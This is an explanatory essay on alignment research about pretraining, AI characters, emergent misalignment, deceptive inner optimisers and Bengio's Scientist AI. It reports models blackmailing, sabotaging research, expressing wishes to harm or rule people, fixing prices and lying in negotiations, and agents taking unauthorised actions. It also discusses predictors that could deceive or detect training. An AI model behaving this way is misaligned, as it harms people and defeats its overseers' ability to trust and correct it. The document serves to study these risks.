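The researchers had written no documents for the textbook questions, so the drop from 40 to 6 per cent shows that the good examples affected the model's behaviour in new situations. The evidence that bad examples do harm is much weaker. A model that chose at random would score 50 per cent, so the scores of 45 and 51 per cent may reflect little more than random choice, and the bad examples had no effect on the textbook questions. The researchers also did only one training run for each condition.

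These results don't distinguish a goal-directed character from a goal-directed predictor. The test measures what the model predicts an AI assistant will do, and a plain predictor would change that prediction after training on millions of documents about well-behaved AIs. A predictor with a hidden goal would learn to give the same answers, because they lower the loss.

The results after assistant training are easier to explain if the earlier training gave the models expectations about how AIs behave than if it gave them lasting aims. The model trained on text about badly behaved AIs became less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may target bad behaviour more easily when the model is already familiar with it. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs made 9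 per cent misaligned choices, against 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary text.

### How long the effect lasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks pretraining has only a minor influence on how aligned a model is. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, it points out that Claude 4 mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, not like the Terminator.

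OpenAI's results give this view some support. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, which the company published in March 2026, compares three copies of a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models. Researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about good AIs, trained another on the same number about bad AIs, and left the third alone. All three then had reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, but no safety training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copies differed in the expected order, though by less than in the original experiment. In more realistic conversations, the copies trained on documents about good and bad AIs showed no consistent difference, and in tests as agents, all three copies had about the same averages.

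Anthropic had more success with documents about a particular character. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on stories about admirable AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, the company's written account of how Claude should behave. In a test that gives the model a chance to blackmail somebody, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. The improvements from this kind of training also lasted through reinforcement learning. The two companies' models, documents and tests all differed, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Later training may have connected the assistant more easily with a detailed description of Claude than with stories about assorted AIs.

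Kutasov and colleagues also ran a test close to the one described above. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 a scenario in which an AI could sabotage cancer research, and changed only the AI's name. The model misbehaved much less when the name was Claude. The weights were the same each time, so at least part of the misbehaviour depended on which character the model was playing. An aim that belonged to the whole model would not by itself explain why the name mattered. But Sonnet 4 had already been trained as an assistant, so the result is weak evidence about the aims of a model trained only to predict.

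In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tried to give models the desired character from the start of pretraining. They inserted short first-person reflections, in the voice of an assistant with good values, into about 10 per cent of the pretraining documents. Their larger models had 3 billion weights and were trained on 500 billion tokens. The reflections reduced risky choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas when included throughout pretraining, but not when added only at the end. The advantage of starting early grew from about 4 percentage points in a smaller model to 19 in the larger one.

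Tice and colleagues, by contrast, found that late documents worked nearly as well as early ones. After assistant training, their model made misaligned choices 13.2 per cent of the time if the good examples had appeared throughout, and 15.2 per cent if they had appeared only in a final stage. The results may differ because Minder and colleagues' reflections are examples of an assistant's voice rather than stories about an assistant.

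The benefit of the reflections also shrank when the later assistant training used responses in a different voice. We would expect this if pretraining had taught the model one character among many, and later training had failed to select it. If the predictor itself had a good aim, the benefit should have depended less on the assistant's voice.

### Training that leaves the motive unclear

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, asked whether such documents can determine a model's motive when its later training is ambiguous. They trained a large open model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for dispatchers of trading ships. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 dispatching decisions in which the choice that followed the charter was always also the most profitable. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed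 the charter 90 per cent of the time. A version trained on documents about profit chose profit 92 per cent of the time.

Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2 per cent) with ones that favoured profit over the charter reduced how often the model followed the charter from 90 to 13 per cent. In conversation, however, the resulting model still endorsed the charter about as often as before. A model's account of its motives is therefore poor evidence about the criterion behind its choices, whether that criterion belongs to a character or to the predictor.

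The documents also helped less with rules that the later examples never demonstrated. Two of the charter's seven rules appeared only in the documents. Training on the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's rate of following those two rules from 19 to 53 per cent, but the benefit fell sharply when the researchers replaced the worked examples of these rules with descriptions.

The experiment tested only priorities that the researchers had put there, so the model could still have a stable aim even though it changed those priorities easily. A deceptive predictor would have no reason to resist a change in how it predicts dispatchers, because going along with the training would serve its aim.

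### Emergent misalignment

A narrow set of bad examples can change a model's behaviour far beyond the task they come from. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. When asked selected questions unrelated to code, the model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, including some that expressed a wish to harm people or rule over them. This is called emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning trained the model only to predict the example answers, so it never rewarded the model for harming anybody.

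Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain this as an inference about character. Training on an answer makes the model more likely to predict the sort of assistant who would give that answer. Suppose the model initially assigns a 1 per cent probability to the assistant being malicious, and a malicious assistant is 20 times as likely as a well-meaning one to hide a flaw in the code. If the model updated by Bayes' rule, one such example would raise the probability to 17 per cent and a second would raise it to 80 per cent. If the user had asked for insecure code, both kinds of assistant would write it, so the example would not change the probability.

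Experiments support that last prediction. When researchers rewrite the prompts so that the user explicitly requests insecure code, training on the same code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues also cite Wang and colleagues, who found that one internal feature of GPT-4o controlled the misalignment more than any other. Strengthening the feature increased the bad behaviour, and weakening it reduced the behaviour. In pretraining documents, the same feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

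Real models don't update like ideal reasoners, however. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, with more severe effects in larger ones. The models learned the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early usually avoided the misalignment while keeping over 90 per cent of task performance. If each flawed example were strong evidence about the assistant's character, the character should have changed much sooner.

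The measurements also depend on which questions researchers ask and how they judge the answers. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on 13 sets of training examples and tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment often behaved badly in quite different ways. The character explanation can accommodate this, since a reckless doctor and a dishonest programmer are different characters, but it would be more convincing if it predicted the differences.

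There is little sign so far that changing the pretraining text prevents emergent misalignment, as might be expected if pretraining supplies the bad characters. Tice and colleagues' documents about good AIs didn't prevent it. In an artificial task environment, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the share of pretraining examples that showed the undesired behaviour from 32.5 to 100 per cent. This had little effect on how widely misalignment spread from an easy task. The lowest share was still about a third, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to a model that had never seen the behaviour.

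Emergent misalignment gives better evidence about characters than the pretraining experiments do, because training on the same code has different effects depending on what the code implies about the assistant. A fixed aim in the predictor would not explain this pattern, but the pattern doesn't rule one out. GPT-4o had also had extensive assistant training before the experiment.

### What might lie behind the assistant

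Marks and colleagues apply the simulator account to finished assistants. In their view, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In one of their examples, researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, and the model went on to say that its goal was to make paperclips. Anthropic's training is very unlikely to have encouraged that goal, but paperclips are a standard example in writing about dangerous AI.

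It is unclear whether the Assistant character accounts for all of a model's goal-directed behaviour. On one extreme view, called the "shoggoth" view after a fictional monster, the model has alien aims and plays the Assistant only to serve them. On the opposite view, called the "operating system" view, the model runs the character without any aims of its own. An intermediate possibility is that a simple mechanism chooses among characters. It might learn to switch characters whenever a user seems bored, for example, and the system would then act to keep people talking even though no character had that aim.

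One of their experiments tests whether preferences appear outside the Assistant's own words. In the prompt, a user promises to flip a coin. If it lands heads, the assistant will calculate the odds of a dice roll; if tails, it will write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The model then completes the user's sentence about how the coin landed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent of the time. Across 50 versions of the prompt, it gave systematically higher probabilities to the outcome that led to the task Claude prefers. The pretrained model that Anthropic built it from usually gave each outcome a probability of about 50 per cent.

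This experiment comes closer than the others to separating the character from the predictor, because the model is predicting the user's words. The pretrained model showed no sign of steering the story towards an outcome. However, the tasks were ones the finished Claude likes or dislikes, and a pretrained model with an unrelated aim would have no reason to steer towards or away from them. A deceptive model would also predict the coin honestly. The result is therefore evidence against one simple kind of preference in the pretrained model, but not against aims in general.

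Later training did change something. The model itself may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, as the shoggoth view suggests. It may instead have learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would prefer, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to other characters. Marks and colleagues think their evidence does little to decide between these explanations. They also report that finished models usually continue text outside a conversation much as pretrained models do. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format, it treated the request as part of a programmer's file and completed the file.

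### Agents trained on reward

AI agents took unauthorised actions in several incidents in 2026. These incidents do not prove that training for prediction produces aims, because companies had also trained the agents with reinforcement learning, which can directly strengthen a tendency to pursue results.

Reinforcement learning can also produce goal-directed behaviour in a network that has no characters. Marks and colleagues point to networks that started with random weights and learned by reward to play chess and Go better than any human. In a language model, training on reward might build a similar ability alongside the characters, or strengthen a character who pursues results ruthlessly. Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations when Anthropic had it run a simulated business for maximum profit. That behaviour could have come from a ruthless business character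 or from a goal that training on reward had created outside any character.

Baines and colleagues' ship experiment shows how much the training method can matter. Using a different model, they compared ordinary fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous task. After fine-tuning, the model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 34 per cent more often than a control model. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 per cent, and both models usually chose profit. A version that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter word for word and still chose profit.

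An agent's bad behaviour can also come from what it learned in pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude 4's blackmail in tests arose mainly because its safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations. When the model had to act as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned from pretraining text about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story. They doubt that reinforcement learning caused the problem, because the misbehaviour declined during that training.

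To find out what training on reward contributed to a particular incident, investigators would have to put the pretrained version of the same model in the same situation. That version might be too poor an agent to carry out the action, and then its good behaviour would be weak evidence. If it did carry out the action, they would still have to vary the character, as Kutasov and colleagues did by changing the name, to see whether the aim changed too.

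## Scientist AI: separating the world model from the answers

Ruthenis thought the decisive remedy for hidden search would be to train a world model directly. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, leads the most developed attempt to design something like that. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Michael Cohen (who debated Christiano about the ideal predictor) and colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI. One part would develop theories of how the world works, another would use them to answer questions, and neither would have goals.

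### Theories and answers

The first part, the world model, would write theories as statements about causes and effects. Each theory would get more weight the shorter it is and the better it predicts the data. The second part, the inference machine, would take a question $X$ and a possible answer $Y$ and give the probability that $Y$ is right. Ideally, that probability is an average over all the theories:

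$$P(Y\mid X,D) = \sum_T P(T\mid D)\,P(Y\mid X,T), \qquad P(T\mid D)\propto 2^{-|T|}\,P(D\mid T)$$

Here $D$ is the data and $|T|$ is the length of theory $T$ in bits.

Suppose two theories explain the SmartVault's footage equally well. In one, the diamond is still there, and in the other, a thief has replaced it with a fake. If the theories are the same length, the system gives each a probability of one half, whereas ordinary training could settle on either. But if the theft theory is ten bits longer, its probability falls to about 0.1 per cent. A user who rejects any plan with more than a 1 per cent risk of theft would reject the plan in the first case and accept it in the second. As with Solomonoff induction, the answer can depend on the language the programmers use to measure length.

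### Training the two parts

Nobody can list every theory, so neural networks would have to approximate these sums. For the world model, Bengio and colleagues suggest generative flow networks, which learn to produce each object with a probability proportional to its score. If one theory scores three times as high as its only rival, such a network should produce it 75 per cent of the time, whereas a network trained to maximise the score would always produce it. Researchers have used generative flow networks to generate causal models from data, but only for short theories in specialised fields. A network can also miss a good theory if its training never covers similar ones.

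The inference machine could learn mostly from artificial examples generated by the world model. The 2025 paper compares this to the game of Go, whose nine rules fit on a page, although playing well takes a large neural network. A program that implements the rules can generate any number of practice games. Similarly, the system would need only enough real data to identify good theories.

The inference machine can influence the world model. Weighing a theory requires calculating how well the theory predicts the data, which is usually too hard to do exactly. The 2025 paper suggests that the inference machine could estimate the result, in which case its errors would affect which theories the world model favours. For a large molecule, for example, the world model would favour approximate chemical theories over quantum physics, because the inference machine couldn't get usable predictions from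 the quantum equations.

### Why the system should have no aims

Training would use fixed data and change only the networks' weights, so influencing the world couldn't improve the training score. This is close to Byrnes's argument about postdiction. The system would also keep no memory between questions, which would make a long-term plan harder to carry out. To avoid self-fulfilling forecasts, a user could ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer. For the bank described earlier, the forecast would presumably be a 10 per cent chance of failure.

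Bengio and colleagues also point out that each question has one correct probability, so the system can't choose between answers to influence people. The exception is a question that assumes something impossible, for which any answer is equally valid. If the network gave the correct probability for every question, its internal workings would hardly matter. But training covers only some questions and stops before the answers are perfect, so an inner optimiser could still affect some answers.

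Finally, they reply to Christiano's argument about the ideal predictor. They argue that a theory with a hidden goal would be longer and so get less weight, and that planning a takeover would use computation that the system needs for its predictions. The point about length doesn't answer Christiano, because in his argument the goal adds nothing to the length of the program. The limit on computation is a better reply. The paper calls for more research on this threat.

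### The 2026 safety argument

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop these ideas into a partly formal argument. Many of them work at LawZero, the research organisation Bengio founded in Montreal.

The Scientist AI design starts by relabelling the training data. Measurements, program outputs and proven statements count as facts, but most other text counts only as evidence that somebody said something. If a flat-earth website claims that the Earth accelerates upwards, the system learns that the website made the claim and has to judge separately whether it is true. This is meant to teach the system to explain what people say instead of imitating them. The paper sets out what the relabelling has to achieve but gives no finished method.

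The paper also defines what it means for training to ignore the consequences of predictions. Roughly, swapping two futures that were equally likely beforehand should make no difference. In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and publishing any forecast between 25 and 75 per cent makes it come true. A predictor that treats the two directions as mirror images might give a 70 per cent chance of a rise at −3, but it must then give 30 per cent at 3, so it can't steer the number towards 5 from every starting point. However, those two forecasts push the number towards 0, and the paper acknowledges that the definition permits this.

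The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

A predictor is dangerous if using it would raise the risk of a specified harm by more than a set amount, even with a safety filter on its answers. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same loss, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The theorem states that the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most $CR$, so if $R$ is one in a billion and $C$ is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. This follows from simple algebra, so the difficult part is showing that $C$ and $R$ are small, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice.

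To suggest how small $R$ might be, the paper gives the example of a filter for a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users, the filter might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If 1 per cent of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one predictor in $10^{20000}$ would make all 10,000. But an inner optimiser is worrying because its mistakes would not be independent. If one random predictor in a million contained a single process that caused them all, $R$ would be at least one in a million. The paper notes that its theorem doesn't assume independence, but the estimate in this example depends heavily on it.

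$C$ is also uncertain. According to the paper, it should be small because training never directly rewards harmful effects. But Hubinger's objection to Byrnes applies here too, since training might favour a deceptive predictor for its simplicity.

### What LawZero has built

LawZero has published a non-technical overview of Scientist AI. It has also published experiments on ordinary language models, though these don't test the Scientist AI design. Researchers disturbed a model's activations while it read one sentence, either by switching some off or by adding random noise. Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion weights could easily tell which sentence was affected. Given labelled examples in the prompt, they could also learn to distinguish the two kinds of disturbance. This matters for deceptive alignment because developers sometimes switch off activations during training, and a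 model that noticed might be able to tell that it was being trained.

None of these publications reports a working Scientist AI. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia to help it train and evaluate the system's core components at scale. For now, the case for the whole system rests on argument and on small-scale work with some of the methods.

### Where the bottleneck goes

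A single probability is a very narrow output. At 16 bits of precision, it holds slightly less information than the most a token can carry. But the inference machine has less to decide than Ruthenis's predictor, because the question already contains a possible answer. It only has to estimate how likely it is that the diamond is in the vault, not select the most important fact about the vault. Training on enough different questions can still require a detailed world model.

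Something else then has to find the possible answers. There are about 1.1 trillion sequences of 20 DNA letters, so a biologist who wants the best one can't ask about each. They would need a program that proposes promising sequences and uses the system to rank them. Together, the program and the system would be an optimiser under the search definition, but the programmers would have built the search deliberately and would know its criterion.

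The inference machine would still have to do the hardest calculations. It may be easy to estimate how likely the grass is to be wet after rain, but estimating how likely it is that rain made the grass wet requires considering snow, sprinklers and every other possible cause. Bengio and colleagues expect the network to make some of these judgments in ways that people can't fully interpret. If good approximations require a learned search, the network could develop one, however clear the theories are.

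The 2026 design weakens the separation further. A part called the Explainer suggests statements that may help answer a question, and the Predictor estimates how likely each is to be true. The Predictor then gives its answer directly or averages over several sets of statements. Much of the system's knowledge of the world is therefore in the same network that produces the answers.

Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous inner optimiser in the Predictor would have to either show up in the explanations or cause many coordinated errors. An explanation could reveal one only if the network can put the relevant knowledge into words, and they accept that some of its knowledge might never appear that way. They also exclude harms that could result from an isolated, modest error, so their argument covers a single well-timed deception only if it involves a very large error.

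### A world model with visible structure

A Bayes net could make the calculations easier to inspect. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Byrnes says that nobody knows what might be happening in layer 100 of a 200-layer network. He thinks a Bayes net, or something like it, would have fewer places where unintended calculations could go unnoticed. He also imagines other parts of the AI constantly reading the net's variables and attaching values to them.

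For example, suppose that a robbery has a 1 per cent chance of happening, that a robber fakes the footage half the time, and that the footage looks normal unless there is a robbery without faking. If it looks normal, the probability of a robbery is

$$\frac{0.01\times 0.5}{0.99 + 0.01\times 0.5} \approx 0.5\%$$

Anyone can check which assumptions produced this number. But a net with 30 yes-or-no variables can require adding up over a billion combinations, and a model of the world would need far more variables. Some nets allow shortcuts, but without them the designers would have to approximate the sum. If they used a neural network for this, the unintended calculations could return.

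Ruthenis's question about what training would reliably produce such a net also remains open. Generative flow networks that write causal models partly answer it at small scale. An ordinary neural network still writes the models, but people can examine them. People might not understand the models, because learned variables don't come with names. Scientist AI would name its variables in words, which helps only if the network uses those words the way people do.

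### Predicting representations instead of pixels

Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, proposed a different approach in 2022, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. His world model would turn the earlier and later footage into internal representations and predict one from the other. In simplified form, the loss is

$$L = \lVert g(f(x)) - f(y)\rVert^2$$

where $x$ is the earlier footage, $y$ is the later footage, $f$ produces the representations and $g$ makes the prediction. The model can leave out details that it can't predict, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. During training, it never has to translate what it knows back into pixels or words, so the narrow output that concerned Ruthenis disappears.

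However, the model could get a perfect score by representing every clip as the same list of zeros. Designers have to prevent this, for example by adding terms to the loss that reward the model for representing different clips differently. Those terms partly determine which details the model keeps, and it might discard a flicker that was the only sign of a fake diamond.

LeCun's full architecture also contains a planner, which searches for actions with a low predicted cost. In a forum discussion of the design, one participant doubted that training would produce another optimiser inside a system that already has one. A second participant replied that each part still has its own task to optimise. The reply is convincing for the world model, because a planner that chooses a robot's movements does not help the world model predict a chess player's moves. Byrnes was moderately optimistic that a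 world model could remain only a world model if its design suited little else. But he expected an AI built around a world model, a planner and learned values to be dangerously misaligned by default, so a safe world model would solve only a small part of the problem.

All these designs still train the world model on a proxy. LeCun's model has to predict representations it helped create. Scientist AI and a Bayes net trained on footage have to explain recorded data, which may fit both a real diamond and a perfect fake. Scientist AI's advantage is that it is supposed to keep both possibilities open, but when the data can't distinguish them, their probabilities depend on assumptions the programmers made in advance.

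### Competing with agents, and becoming one

Scientist AI might also be less capable than the systems it is meant to replace. According to the 2025 paper, methods that use learned world models have generally done less well than methods that don't. Bengio and colleagues argue in 2026 that their system could in principle recover everything an ordinary language model predicts, since relabelling text doesn't remove information. They haven't tested this, and their design doesn't start from a pretrained language model, so LawZero would have to pay for pretraining from scratch. Averaging over explanations would also increase the computation needed for each answer.

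The gap would also matter for safety, because one planned use of Scientist AI is to check the actions of other AIs. The 2025 paper says the checker must be at least as capable as the AI it checks. As a stopgap, the paper proposes fine-tuning an existing advanced model as the checker, which would be quicker but lose some of the safety advantages of training from scratch.

A user could also turn the system into an agent by asking which action would best achieve a goal, carrying it out, reporting the result and asking again. The user would supply the goal, so the system would not need one of its own. The proposed safeguard is a filter that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the risk of harm too much. But small increases that pass the filter can add up. If the risk starts at one in 1,000 and each of 50 answers raises the log-odds of harm by 0.1, the final risk is about 13 per cent.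 The 2026 paper describes this problem and says that developers would also have to limit the total risk.

Someone with full control of the system could remove the filter. The 2026 safety argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, and Bengio and colleagues say in the 2025 paper that preventing it will also require laws and international treaties.
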